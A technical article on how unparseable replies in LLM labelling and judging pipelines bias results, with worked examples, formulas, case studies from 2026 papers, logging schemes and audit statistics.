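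The figures of 15% and 24% are worst-case bounds. The true rate must lie between them, no matter how the 90 reviews should have been labelled. The gap between the bounds always equals the overall failure rate, here nine percentage points. The bounds hold regardless of why replies fail, as long as the parsed labels are right.

In general, let p be the true share of complaints, f₁ the failure rate among complaints and f₀ the failure rate among other reviews. Then:

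Rate after discarding = p(1 − f₁) ÷ [p(1 − f₁) + (1 − p)(1 − f₀)]

Lower bound (all failures recorded as "not a complaint") = p(1 − f₁)

Upper bound (all failures recorded as complaints) = p + (1 − p)f₀

Subtracting p from the first formula gives the error from discarding, where f is the overall failure rate:

Error = p(1 − p)(f₀ − f₁) ÷ (1 − f)

For the shop, the error is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.25) ÷ 0.91, or −3.5 percentage points. It is zero only if the two failure rates are equal. The table shows three ways to distribute the same 90 failures.

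| Complaints that fail | Other reviews that fail | Rate after discarding | Rate if failures become "not a complaint" | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 200 (9%) | 72 of 800 (9%) | 20.0% | 18.2% | 18.2–27.2% |
| 50 of 200 (25%) | 40 of 800 (5%) | 16.5% | 15.0% | 15.0–24.0% |
| 10 of 200 (5%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 20.9% | 19.0% | 19.0–28.0% |

A developer who knows only that 9% of replies failed can't tell which row applies. Discarding the failed replies gives the correct rate in the top row. Defaulting to "not a complaint" makes the rate too low in every row, because it misses every complaint whose reply failed.

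### When dropping replies is harmless

Statisticians describe data as "missing completely at random" when the chance of a gap doesn't depend on the record. A server that drops one request in fifty regardless of content would produce such gaps. Discarding the affected records makes the dataset smaller and the estimates a little less precise, but it doesn't bias them.

Data are "missing at random" when the chance of a gap depends only on things the pipeline knows about every record, such as the length of the review. This kind of gap can be corrected for. Suppose 800 reviews are short, 10% of them are complaints, and 5% of them get replies that fail to parse. The other 200 are long, 60% of them are complaints, and 30% of them get replies that fail. Within each group, failure is unrelated to the label. Discarding the failures leaves 160 complaints in 900 reviews, or 17.8%, although the true rate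 is again 20%. The complaint rates within the two groups are still right, so the shop can recover the true rate by weighting them by the original group sizes: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%. It can only do this if it has kept the reviews whose replies failed.

In the remaining case, "missing not at random", failure depends on the missing label even among reviews that match on everything the pipeline recorded. No calculation on the parsed labels can detect or correct this, so somebody has to label some of the failed reviews.

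Comparisons can remain accurate even when parse failures bias the data. In the worked example, discarding the failures multiplies the odds of a complaint by (1 − f₁)/(1 − f₀), which is about 0.79. If the two failure rates stay the same from month to month, this factor cancels when the shop compares the odds in March and April. It doesn't cancel if the shop changes its model or rewords its prompt in between. A switch from the top row of the table to the middle row would make complaints appear to fall from 20% to 16.5% with no change in the customers.

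### Failures that depend on the experiment

Unequal failure rates of this kind affected an experiment on model judges. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested whether a judge that has just answered "no" several times becomes more likely to answer "no" again. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about code, online comments and meals. Each question came either on its own or after 5 to 50 earlier questions whose answers were mostly "no", mostly "yes" or evenly split.

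Of 84,088 replies, 5,965 (7.09%) yielded no label. The failure rate was 9.7% for questions asked on their own, 6.3% after mostly "no" answers, 7.4% after mostly "yes" answers and 7.0% after a balanced mix of the two. With so many replies, differences this large would almost never arise by chance. Questions asked on their own probably failed more often because the model had no earlier answers as examples of the expected form, though the experiment didn't test this.

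Two models produced 68% of the failures. The parser failed on 28.4% of replies from the open-weight Qwen3 30B and 22.3% of those from the closed Claude Opus 4.6, but on only 4 of 8,190 from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Temkit found that Qwen3 30B and Opus often gave conditional answers such as "This depends on ...", which the parser could not read as yes or no. Such answers are presumably more common for borderline questions, where the judges' verdicts shifted most.

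On average, a conversation's history moved the probability of "no" by only about five percentage points. In every condition, the share of replies that could not be parsed was larger than that. The published standardized effect size (the average shift divided by its standard deviation) was −0.17. It became −0.025 when the unreadable replies were filled in the least favourable way, and −0.32 when they were filled in the most favourable way. The effect has the same direction in both cases, but its size could be close to zero or nearly double the published figure.

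Temkit considers both extremes implausible, since every missing reply would have to push the result the same way. That seems right, and leaving out Opus didn't change the −0.17. But Opus's failure rate barely varied between conditions, so removing it is a weak test, and the effect of the larger group of failures from Qwen3 30B remains largely untested.

An earlier parser caused a different distortion. It had more patterns for "no" than for "yes" and checked for "no" first, so it labeled hedged replies "no". Replacing it with a symmetrical parser changed 1,643 stored labels from "no" to "yes" and moved the effect size from −0.14 to −0.17 on the 75,898 replies collected by then. Worst-case bounds would not have covered this error, because they are valid only if every parsed label is correct.

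### Failures that remove the richest documents

The share of data an extraction pipeline loses can be far higher than its failure rate, because one reply may contain many records. Price, Miller and colleagues (*HUGO-CS*, 2026) used OpenAI's closed model o4-mini to collect experiments from 3,347 articles on cold spraying, which builds up metal parts by firing powder at a surface at supersonic speed. For each article, the model returned a JSON list of experiments, with up to 144 fields per experiment.

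Only 37 replies (1.1%) were unreadable. Some had misplaced braces or missing delimiters, some hit the length limit, and some were conversational openings with no data. Failures were most common among the longest replies, which contained the most experiments.

When people labelled those 37 articles by hand, they found 261 experiments in 33 of them, or 7.9 per article. The pipeline had found 3,366 experiments in the 1,074 articles with readable results, or 3.1 per article. Part of the difference arises because people can read results off a graph and the text-only pipeline couldn't. For a fairer comparison, Price and colleagues also hand-labelled 20 articles picked at random from those without a detected problem. Nineteen of these contained experiments, at 4.2 per article, so the failed articles still had nearly twice as many experiments each.

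If the researchers had discarded the unreadable replies, which made up 1.1% of the total, they would have lost about 7% of the experiments known at that point (261 of 3,627). The lost experiments would have come from the largest studies, which tend to vary several conditions within one laboratory and are therefore especially useful for learning how those conditions interact.

After automatic corrections, 40 articles in the same project still had replies that parsed but didn't fit the schema. Hand labelling these articles added 122 experiments that the model had missed and removed 68 that didn't belong in the dataset. Eight of the articles contained no eligible experiments. Discarding every reply that broke the schema would therefore have removed some bad data along with the good.

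### When a judge fails on one system more than another

The choice between dropping parse failures and giving them a default verdict can decide which system wins a comparison. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared seven systems on 3,772 questions about medicines. Two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and gpt-oss-120b, judged each answer and returned a JSON record with the verdict "Yes", "Partial" or "No".

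DrugClaw, the researchers' own system, has a quick "linear" mode and a slower "graph" mode that combines more evidence. The judges returned unparseable verdicts on 47% and 50% of the graph mode's answers and on 30% and 35% of the linear mode's, but on almost none of the other systems' answers, so the text being judged affected whether the judge kept to its format. Wang and colleagues attribute the graph mode's higher rate to its longer answers, which make several claims at once. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the linear mode's answers are short and direct, and the judges still failed on about a third of them.

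The main results exclude unparseable verdicts, but an appendix counts them as "No". The table shows the overall score, which is weighted 40% on verdicts and 60% on citation quality.

| System | Llama judge: failures dropped | Llama judge: failures count as "No" | gpt-oss judge: failures dropped | gpt-oss judge: failures count as "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrugClaw, graph mode | 0.632 | 0.504 | 0.623 | 0.489 |
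| DrugClaw, linear mode | 0.626 | 0.548 | 0.591 | 0.512 |
| GPT-5 alone | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.494 | 0.490 |

DrugClaw's graph mode ranks first under both judges when parse failures are dropped. When failures are counted as "No", linear mode leads and graph mode falls just below GPT-5 without tools. Wang and colleagues describe their ranking as robust because one of DrugClaw's modes comes first either way, which is true but doesn't help a user choose between the modes.

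The overall score also understates the change, because its citation part doesn't depend on the judges. By the Llama judge's verdicts alone, graph mode scores 0.685 on the answers with a readable verdict. If the missing 47% all count as "No", its score is about 0.36, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5. If they all count as "Yes", it is about 0.83. This range is too wide to tell much about the quality of graph mode's answers.

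Counting every failure as "No" is probably too harsh, because a judge's broken JSON isn't evidence that the answer was wrong, and graph mode did well on the answers that both judges could handle. But dropping the failures means assuming that the unjudged half is as good as the judged half. If long, complicated answers cause the failures, the two halves differ in a way that could affect accuracy.

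Dropping failures also affected the measured agreement between the judges. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.88 over 22,471 answers, after the researchers excluded 3,933 for which at least one verdict was unreadable. DrugClaw's two modes account for 82% of the exclusions. The high agreement therefore applies mainly to answers that were easy to judge in the required format.

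### Reporting a range instead of a single figure

A study can also publish its result under more than one rule. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested models that read a safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then return a JSON verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". The researchers reworded the policy without changing its meaning and counted how often the verdict flipped, subtracting the flips that occurred when they reran the identical prompt.

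Three of the four main judges always returned a readable verdict in this test, but Google's closed model Gemini-3-Flash sometimes did not, even with up to two retries. Of its 300 cases, 55 had no usable verdicts under the original policy, so the researchers set them aside. The other 245 cases, each with three rewordings of the policy, gave 735 pairs of verdicts, but in 153 of them the reply to the reworded policy was malformed.

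Weng and colleagues report the excess flip rate as a range, from 7.6% on the 582 complete pairs to 26.6% if each of the 153 broken pairs counts as a flip.

The 7.6% figure is based on the assumption that the broken pairs would have flipped as often as the complete ones, so it isn't the true minimum. If none of them had flipped, the rate would be about 6%. Treating all three rewordings of the 55 excluded cases as unknown widens the range to roughly 5% to 40%. A figure calculated after dropping failures always lies between the worst-case bounds, so it can't serve as either one.

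Gemini-3-Flash was the least stable judge by excess flip rate, whatever its missing verdicts would have been, because the other three judges had rates of only 1.1% to 3.6%. But the judges' order on the study's combined score, where higher is better, remains uncertain. Depending on the missing verdicts, Gemini-3-Flash scores between 0.03 and 0.41, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 0.28.

When some results are missing, bounds on an outcome's share are least informative if the outcome is rare. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) repeated recorded tool calls on live servers to see whether the results had changed. Of the 938 calls that completed, 33% gave identical results and only 0.4% were clearly broken, for example because a tool's schema had changed. Another 320 calls, about 25% of the total, failed for unknown reasons. If all 320 count as broken, the share of broken calls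 rises from 0.4% to 26%. The share of identical results could be anywhere from about 25% to 50%, depending on how the failed calls are counted. The same arithmetic applies to unparseable replies.

### When the default label barely matters

Some studies give parse failures a default label with little effect on their results. Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, asked two closed models, GPT-4o and Claude, to rate texts on five-point scales of offensiveness and politeness. The parser failed on 25 replies, which they recorded as "not offensive" or "not polite" to keep their different prompts comparable. With more than 5,000 texts in the study, 25 labels can't have changed the overall results.

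The failures weren't random. Fourteen came from Polish texts, for which GPT-4o gave its rating in Polish instead of English, so the parser didn't recognize it. Eight came from very short texts or questions, which led GPT-4o to ask for more input. The other three involved the names of famous actors and triggered Claude's copyright protections.

In a dataset with thousands of Polish comments, the same rule could record a large share of them as inoffensive, and an analyst might conclude that Polish speakers were unusually polite. On the politeness scale, the rule would make them look rude. Recording failures as the lowest score therefore biases the results in a direction that depends on whether the scale is labeled "offensiveness" or "politeness".

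### Is a collapse into "Other" a format error?

When a dataset has too many "No" or "Other" labels, the model may have given those answers itself, even if they look like a parser's defaults. *MultiSoc-4D*, a collection of more than 58,000 social media comments, mostly in Bengali, appears to be an example. Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) had four closed models (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok) label each comment's topic and sentiment, and whether it was hateful or sarcastic. The prompt told the models to answer "Other", "Neutral" or "No" when they were unsure.

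The models marked 95.4% of comments as not hateful and 96.4% as not sarcastic. On 500 comments that people also labelled, the models missed on average about 80% of the hateful comments and 75% of the sarcastic ones.

Every one of these answers is a permitted label, so a wrong "No" is a value error rather than a format error. Pramanik and colleagues attribute these errors to the prompt's instruction about unclear cases.

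The instruction can't be the whole explanation, though, because Claude received it too and used "Other" for 169 of the 500 comments, compared with 291 for the human labellers and 390 to 441 for the other three models. Claude also used "Neutral" far less often than the humans did. The humans followed the same guidelines without a similar collapse. Testing the prompt without the instruction would show how much it contributes.

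Parse failures can add to a model's own classification errors. Suppose a model misses 75% of sarcastic comments, and its replies fail to parse for a quarter of the rest. If the pipeline records failures as "No", only about 19% of the sarcastic comments are labeled sarcastic (0.25 × 0.75). Storing failures under a separate code, such as "parse_failed", distinguishes them from the model's actual "No" answers.

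A shared default can also make models appear to agree. In *MultiSoc-4D*, all four models gave the same answer on sarcasm for the great majority of comments because they nearly always chose "No". Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among several raters, was about −0.001, so the models agreed no more than chance would predict. A parser that recorded every model's failures as "No" would raise raw agreement in the same way.

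### What a model trained on the data learns

Many pipelines use the labels to train a smaller model, often called a student, which can reproduce any bias in the labels on new texts.

In the worked example, discarding failures leaves the student 150 of the 200 complaints to learn from. Recording failures as "not a complaint" also leaves 150, but it adds the other 50 to the training data with the wrong label. About 6% of the "not a complaint" examples (50 of 850) would be complaints. These errors all mislabel complaints as non-complaints, so collecting more data from the same pipeline wouldn't average them out.

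Suppose an ideal student learns the probabilities in its training data exactly, and a quarter of complaints fail to parse, regardless of their text. If the pipeline records failures as "not a complaint", a review that is truly a complaint with probability q is labeled a complaint with probability 0.75q. A student that predicts "complaint" when the learned probability is above 50% will then do so only when q is above about 67%. If the pipeline instead discards failures, and 5% of non-complaints also fail, the threshold is about 56%. Both students miss borderline complaints, but the one trained on defaulted labels misses more.

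When failure depends only on the length of the text, dropping failures leaves the threshold unchanged but gives the student fewer long reviews to train on, so the student is likely to be less accurate on them. Its score on a test set made by the same pipeline may not reveal this, because that test set also has fewer long reviews.

Filters in pipelines that generate new training examples can cause a similar loss. Suppose a second model checks each example, returns an empty reply for 20% of the examples, and accepts 75% of the rest. If the program treats an empty reply as a rejection, only 60% of the examples survive. If long examples cause most of the empty replies, the remaining examples will also be shorter and simpler on average.

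Pramanik and colleagues trained more than 40 models, from simple classifiers to language models with eight billion parameters or more, on the *MultiSoc-4D* labels. For sarcasm, the best model of each type was about 96% accurate when tested against labels from the same source. But always answering "No" would be almost exactly as accurate, and the models had learned very little about sarcasm. Macro-F1, which averages F1 scores across classes so that rare ones count as much as common ones, was between 0.54 and 0.59, compared with about 0.49 for always answering "No".

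The student models did better on hatefulness in the same kind of test, with macro-F1 scores of 0.71 to 0.77. But on the 500 comments with human labels, the best students scored only about 0.44 for both hatefulness and sarcasm, which is lower than the score of about 0.48 they would get by always answering "No". Their high accuracy on the pipeline's own labels had hidden this problem.

These results fit the idea that students inherit a collapse into default labels, but they don't prove it. Sarcasm is hard to detect even with good labels, and 500 human-labelled comments are too few to train the same models on clean data at the same scale. The wrong labels also came from the models' own choices. A direct test of parse failures would handle the failures in one set of raw replies in several ways, train the same student on each version, and compare the students on human labels.

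If the pipeline uses raw replies as training examples, malformed text can also reach the student directly and make it more likely to produce similar text. If a random 2% of the examples have a code fence, a student that matched its training data exactly would add a fence to about 2% of its replies when sampling, and almost never with greedy decoding. If the fences all appear on one kind of input, the student can learn to add one every time it sees that kind.

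Truncated replies may be worse, because training software often adds an end-of-reply control token after each example. If the example stops in the middle of a record, the student learns to stop there. Raising the length limit later won't help, because the student generates the end token itself, and the finish reason will be recorded as a normal stop.

A pipeline can avoid copying these faults by parsing each reply, checking the record and rebuilding the training example from the record's fields. The student then trains only on valid JSON in a consistent layout. This doesn't restore the records that failed to parse, so the student's examples will still underrepresent the kinds of input that the first model most often failed to format correctly.

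## How can these failures be detected and measured in generated data?

A finished dataset does not show which replies the pipeline dropped, repaired or guessed at, so measuring format errors requires deciding before the run what to save.

### What to save from each call

Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a log of rejected records into CuratorKIT, a Python library for producing training data. Each record carries a history that lists every processing step's name and version, the time, free-form notes and a hash of the settings (a short code that changes whenever the settings do). When the parser can't read a model's reply, the library marks the record "generation_parse_failed" and keeps the raw reply in its history. All rejected records go into one file, and a second file counts the records at each stage. The developers treat any step that silently drops a record as a bug. However,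 a user's own preprocessing function can still drop a row by returning nothing, so anyone who writes one should count the rows before and after it.

A rejection log helps only if someone reads it. In one test, the library's filters received 184 generated examples in four batches: one with passwords and keys, one with personal details, one with hostile language, and a clean control. The first filter, which looks for passwords and keys, rejected all 184, including the clean batch. Bhattacharjee and colleagues take this as confirmation that the order of the filters works, but the clean examples should have passed. Counting rejections by batch exposes this kind of false alarm immediately.

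For the blender review, the shop could save a row like this for every attempt:

~~~
review_id        R-10482
attempt          1
model, server    exact versions
settings_hash    changes with the prompt, schema or sampling settings
raw_reply        full text, control tokens left in
finish_reason    stop
tokens_used      41
parser_version   7
parser_rule      strict JSON
outcome          ok
label            complaint
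~~~

Developers can easily forget to record the parser's version and the rule that matched. If they later fix a parser bug, the version identifies the labels that came from the old code, and the new code can reread the saved replies without another call to the model. The finish reason identifies truncated replies, so researchers can check whether those replies affect the results. *TAF-MED* (2026), which tested whether chatbots keep refusing unsafe requests about self-treatment, stored the finish reason for every request and repeated the main analysis without the truncated replies.

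### Separate codes for separate failures

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether 25 judge models changed their verdicts when the instruction was reworded. In each of the 880 items, a judge had to check a statement, rate a summary from 1 to 5, or choose the better of two passages or two responses. The study coded each reply as a verdict if a strict parser could map it to a permitted label, as a refusal if the provider's server flagged it as declined, and as malformed if it was completed but contained no readable label.

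Refusals and malformed replies need separate codes because combining them can overstate the format failure rate. On 1,000 calls about COVID-19 research passages, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model, returned 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 malformed replies. Counting both refusals and malformed replies as format failures would give a rate of 41.7%. Among the 751 calls the model tried to answer, the malformed rate was 22.4%. A clearer format instruction might lower that rate, but it would not reduce the refusals.

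Providers flag refusals differently. Anthropic's interface returns the stop reason "refusal", servers that copy OpenAI's interface return "content_filter", and Google's returns "SAFETY" or "RECITATION". A program that checks for only one of these conventions will report zero refusals from providers that use the others and count those refusals as malformed output.

*JudgeSense* recorded no flagged refusals from its open-weight judges. That may partly reflect the method, because a downloaded model can refuse in ordinary prose and finish with a normal stop reason, and *JudgeSense* would count that reply as malformed. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026), which gave models a role and asked them to write programs, refusals in character did end with a normal stop. Six replies from GPT-5.5 were empty because they had hit the length limit. The study scored the refusals as zero and treated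 the truncated replies as missing.

A refusal can be valid JSON. When *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, removed the images from its questions, some GPT-5 models returned a well-formed record with an empty answer list and a note that the figure was missing. The benchmark marks refusals, parse failures, server errors and missing items as wrong. This is defensible in an exam, and the benchmark's scorer also stores a description of any server error. In a labelling pipeline, an operator with only one combined count would not know whether to change the prompt or restart the server.

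Infrastructure errors need their own error code because they are not evidence about the model. Two of the *JudgeSense* runs stopped early when the account ran out of money, one of them after 44 of 260 rows.

| Code | Evidence | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | strict parser accepts the first reply | validate and store |
| Recovered | a repair, looser parser or later attempt yields a record | validate, store with a flag, audit |
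| Truncated | finish reason is "length" and no record is readable | raise the limit or shorten the schema |
| Malformed | normal stop, but no readable record | read the raw reply and the rendered prompt |
| Refused | provider's flag, refusal in prose, or an empty field with an excuse | send to a person or another model |
| Infrastructure | timeout, server error or no reply | run again |

### Six rates and their denominators

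Let N be the number of inputs the pipeline was meant to process. Let S be the number whose first reply the strict parser accepts unchanged, and R the number that yield a record only after a repair, a looser parser or another attempt. The remaining N − S − R inputs are lost. Let V be the number of parsed records that pass the validator.

| Measure | Formula | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| First-attempt strict parse rate | S ÷ N | all inputs |
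| Recovered rate | R ÷ N | all inputs |
| Schema-valid rate | V ÷ (S + R) | all parsed records |
| Field accuracy | correct values ÷ values checked | values in a random sample of valid records |
| Fully correct record rate | records with no wrong value ÷ records checked | records in the same sample |
| Agreement across runs | Σ nₖ(nₖ − 1) ÷ [n(n − 1)] | all pairs of runs on one input |

If the fallback rule runs whenever the strict parser fails, the non-compliance rate is one minus the strict parser's success rate. The validator also has to run on recovered records, because output wrapped in a code fence may violate the schema too.

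Using all inputs as the denominator makes the strict, recovered and lost shares add up to 100%. To compare how well two models follow a format, it's fairer to divide by the calls each model attempted, as Bellibatlu and colleagues did. In *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, Rahman (2026) planned 720 calls to the model GLM-5.2, but seven produced only connection or timeout errors. The parser accepted 470 replies, or 65.3% of the planned calls and 65.9% of the remaining 713. The gap between these rates is trivial here, but after a long server outage it could be larger than the gap between two models.

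Retries need to be counted separately because they can hide most of a format problem. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) checked AI-written clinical notes and allowed one retry for each of 2,428 samples. Twenty-two samples needed the retry and 20 of them recovered, so the failure rate was 0.9% on the first attempt and 0.08% at the end. Someone who saw only the final rate would underestimate how often the model breaks its format by a factor of eleven, and wouldn't notice if the next version of the prompt doubled the number of retries. Even a few final losses can matter. One of the two lost records was the reference copy for a consultation, so every comparison with it dropped out of that run.

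Average field accuracy can be much higher than the share of records that are fully correct. *Can LLMs Predict Polymer Physics Just by Reading Synthesis and Processing Prose?* (2026) reports a manual check of 120 records extracted from papers. The sample field was correct in all 120 records, the property in 109, the value in 113 and the unit in 113. Accuracy averaged 94.8% per field, but only 101 records (84.2%) were correct in every field. If errors had been independent across fields, about 80.5% of records would have been fully correct, so the errors overlapped slightly more than chance would predict. The check covered only parseable records and could not detect properties that the model had overlooked.

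In the agreement formula, n is the number of runs on one input and nₖ is the number that returned answer k. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses this formula with five runs per requirement. If four of five runs return "complaint" and one returns "not a complaint", 6 of the 10 pairs agree, so the agreement is 0.6, not 0.8. The pipeline then averages the agreement over inputs.

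Comparisons of repeated runs should use labels or field values, not raw text. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that the free text from repeated runs matched exactly less than 5% of the time, even when the agent had called the same tools in the same order. A parse failure should count as disagreeing with every other run, including other parse failures. Otherwise, a model that never produced a readable reply would score a perfect 1. Leaving out failed runs can also inflate the score. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) had models repeat a data analysis and compared their results with a person's. Some set-ups completed the last step only 60% of the time but could still score highly, because the score covered only completed runs.

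Agreement can be low even at temperature zero. In *JudgeSense*, Qwen3-8B gave the same coherence rating both times on only 72.8% of summaries at that setting, while Llama-3.1-8B did so on all of them. A judge that makes the same mistake every time also scores 1, so agreement doesn't measure accuracy.

### When the parse rate rises and the data gets worse

Rahman's experiment is a reason not to treat the parse rate as a general sign of health, as operators often do. It used 60 cases based on complaints to a US consumer finance regulator, and the model had to make a decision, audit it and handle escalations. Each case came in a clean version and three damaged ones: one compressed, one with parts missing and one with conflicting evidence added.

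In the decision stage, the parser accepted 51% of replies to the clean cases and 85% of replies to the compressed ones. The parse rate was higher in all nine comparisons between damaged and clean evidence, though in three of them the difference could be due to chance. Meanwhile the share of successful replies fell from between 42% and 52% to zero. Rahman calls a reply that parses but isn't successful "false assurance":

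False assurance rate = parsed but unsuccessful replies ÷ all retained replies

For the compressed decisions, this is 51/60, or 85%. This isn't the share of decisions that were wrong, because a reply counts as successful only if the model gives a positive judgment in one of the reply's fields. A model that correctly reported inadequate evidence could count as a failure. The rise in the parse rate doesn't depend on that field, so a sudden improvement in the parse rate is a reason to look at the inputs.

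### Checks that a program can run

Most of these checks take a few lines of code. Most can also raise false alarms.

| Check | What triggers it | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Control-token text | a stored field contains the spelling of a control token | the input contained the same text |
| Unbalanced tags | opening and closing tags in the raw reply don't pair up | the chat template put the opening tag in the prompt |
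| Unlisted label | a value isn't on the permitted list | different capitals or another language |
| Truncation | the finish reason is "length" | the record was complete before the limit |
| Item count | a reply about 50 inputs has fewer than 50 labels | none |
| Contradiction | the label differs from the conclusion of the reasoning | the reasoning mentions several labels |

The item count matters when one prompt covers many inputs. One part of *JudgeSense* sent items to the judge in batches of 50, and one batch came back eight items short. The researchers reran it because a missing label would have shifted every later label in the batch onto the wrong item. The contradiction check comes from *MindTopo* (2026), a spatial reasoning test that counts it as a format failure when a model's reasoning reaches one answer but its answer field contains another.

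A check for labels outside the permitted list can't find those that a fallback rule has already replaced with permitted ones. *NovelAPIBench* (2026), for example, uses a model to sort programming errors into classes. If the model's reply is malformed, the code assigns one of two real classes, depending on whether the program mentions a certain function. The totals for those two classes then include an unknown number of parse failures.

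For label counts, sampling error gives a first threshold for raising an alarm. If 20% of reviews are normally complaints, the share in a batch of 1,000 has a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. A batch with 15% complaints is therefore about four standard deviations below normal. A new product or a holiday could also cause such a drop, so an alarm should prompt someone to read 50 raw replies rather than trigger an automatic correction.

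Failure rates need to be split up, because an average can hide a severe local problem. These are the percentages of malformed outputs for six open-weight judges in *JudgeSense*, all at temperature zero.

| Judge | Statement: yes or no | Summary: 1 to 5 | Passages: A or B | Responses: A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 8.2 | 11.2 |
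| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11.4 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.2 | 0.0 |

Gemma failed only on passages, and Qwen3.8-27B failed mostly on the simplest of the four questions. Failures should also be measured separately for each set of prompt wordings. Sonnet's malformed rate on the passages was 32.7% under one set and 12.2% under the other, so the researchers did not treat its changed verdicts as changes of judgment.

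The shop can easily split the failures by input length, but splitting them by class is harder because a failed reply has no label. It could use something it knows about every review, such as the star rating, in place of the class, or label a sample of the failures by hand.

The checks can break as well. Bellibatlu and colleagues wrote their checks so that one that can't read its data fails instead of passing. Otherwise, a renamed field could make every future run appear free of errors.

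### An audit of 50,000 records

Suppose the shop processes 50,000 reviews. The strict parser accepts 48,000 first replies (96%), a looser parser recovers 1,500 (3%), and 500 (1%) are lost. The shop draws 300 of the recovered records at random, and a person reads those reviews without seeing the stored labels. Eighteen of the 300 labels are wrong.

The estimated error rate is 18/300, or 6%, which suggests about 90 wrong labels among the 1,500. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where p is the observed rate, n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

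[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here it runs from 3.8% to 9.3%, or from about 57 to 139 wrong labels. (The true range is slightly narrower, because the sample covers a fifth of the group.)

The groups were sampled separately because a single sample of 300 from all the stored records would have contained only about nine recovered ones, too few to estimate their error rate reliably. The strict records still need their own sample because there are so many of them that even a low error rate, such as 3 in 300, could mean many wrong records.

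| Group | Records | Wrong in sample of 300 | Error rate (95% interval) | Estimated wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 48,000 | 3 | 1% (0.3–2.9%) | 480 (about 160 to 1,390) |
| Recovered | 1,500 | 18 | 6% (3.8–9.3%) | 90 (about 57 to 139) |
| Lost | 500 | no labels to check | | |

The recovered records are six times as likely to be wrong, but the strict group contains most of the wrong labels and most of the uncertainty, so the next hour of auditing should probably go to that group. Discarding all the recovered records would remove about 1,410 correct labels to get rid of 90 wrong ones. It's better to check which parser rule produced each of the 18 errors. If 15 of them came from a last-resort keyword search, the shop can drop that rule and keep the rest.

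The audit doesn't prove that the recovery step caused the extra errors, because confusing reviews may lead a model both to ramble and to choose the wrong label. Reading the raw replies shows whether the model gave the right label and the parser changed it, or the model itself was wrong. The 500 lost reviews leave the worst-case bounds on the complaint rate only one percentage point apart, which may be good enough without further labelling.

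### Zero failures in 72,620 judgments

The error rate can be above zero even when an audit finds no errors. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent records is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no errors in 300 records, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 480 wrong labels among the shop's 48,000 strict records.

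*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* has the largest sample in this literature with no recorded failures. None of the 72,620 judgments by its closed judge model, GPT-4o-mini, was labeled "unknown". The rule of three would put the true rate below about 0.004%, but there are two reasons to be cautious about that estimate.

One problem is that the judgments weren't independent. The main comparison ran 90 prompts on four models, up to 100 times each at a given temperature, and failures tend to cluster on particular prompts. If each of the 360 combinations of model and prompt counted as a single observation, the limit would be about 0.8%. The right limit lies between that and the figure calculated by treating every judgment as independent.

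The other is the meaning of "unknown". Before falling back on its keyword search, the parser removed code fences, took the first span in braces, and renamed keys such as "classification" to "label". A reply could become "unknown" only if all of these steps, including the keyword search, failed to produce a label. The zero is therefore a lost rate, the share of replies with no recoverable label, and the first-attempt strict parse rate could have been anything. The zero also doesn't rule out wrong labels from the keyword search, since "harmful" is part of another permitted label, "mixed_gibberish_harmful".

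The author also reviewed 100 random judgments by hand. Even if all 100 were right, by the rule of three the error rate could be as high as 3%, or more than 2,000 of the 72,620 judgments.

### People, second parsers and model re-readers

People are poor at mechanical checks, even though their judgment is the usual standard for whether a label fits a text. Verma built a program that sorts failed replies by cause, then labelled 100 of them by hand without seeing the program's answers. The program's labels matched Verma's on 34 of 40 code fences and 23 of 30 identifiers that broke a naming rule, but on only 12 of 30 strings that exceeded a length cap. Some of those 18 disagreements may be Verma's mistakes, because the screen cut out the middle of long replies and few people can tell by eye whether a string has 200 characters or 210. In an earlier round, four disagreements turned out to be human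 errors, including a reported code fence that wasn't there.

A human check is also less informative when the reviewers can see the model's labels. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), three reviewers each examined 60 error labels written by GPT-6 Astra Pro and changed none of them. The paper describes this as confirmation of visible labels, not independent agreement. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated witnesses, gave its human annotators the same definitions as the judge model but withheld the judge's scores, so a disagreement is more informative.

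A second parser takes very little compute, so it can run on every reply. It's most useful when it works differently from the first. The witness study's parser takes everything from the first opening brace to the last closing brace, while the stress test's parser stops after the first object. If a model writes one record and then another to replace it, the witness study's parser fails and the stress test's parser stores the replaced record. Disagreement between the two would flag the reply for a closer look.

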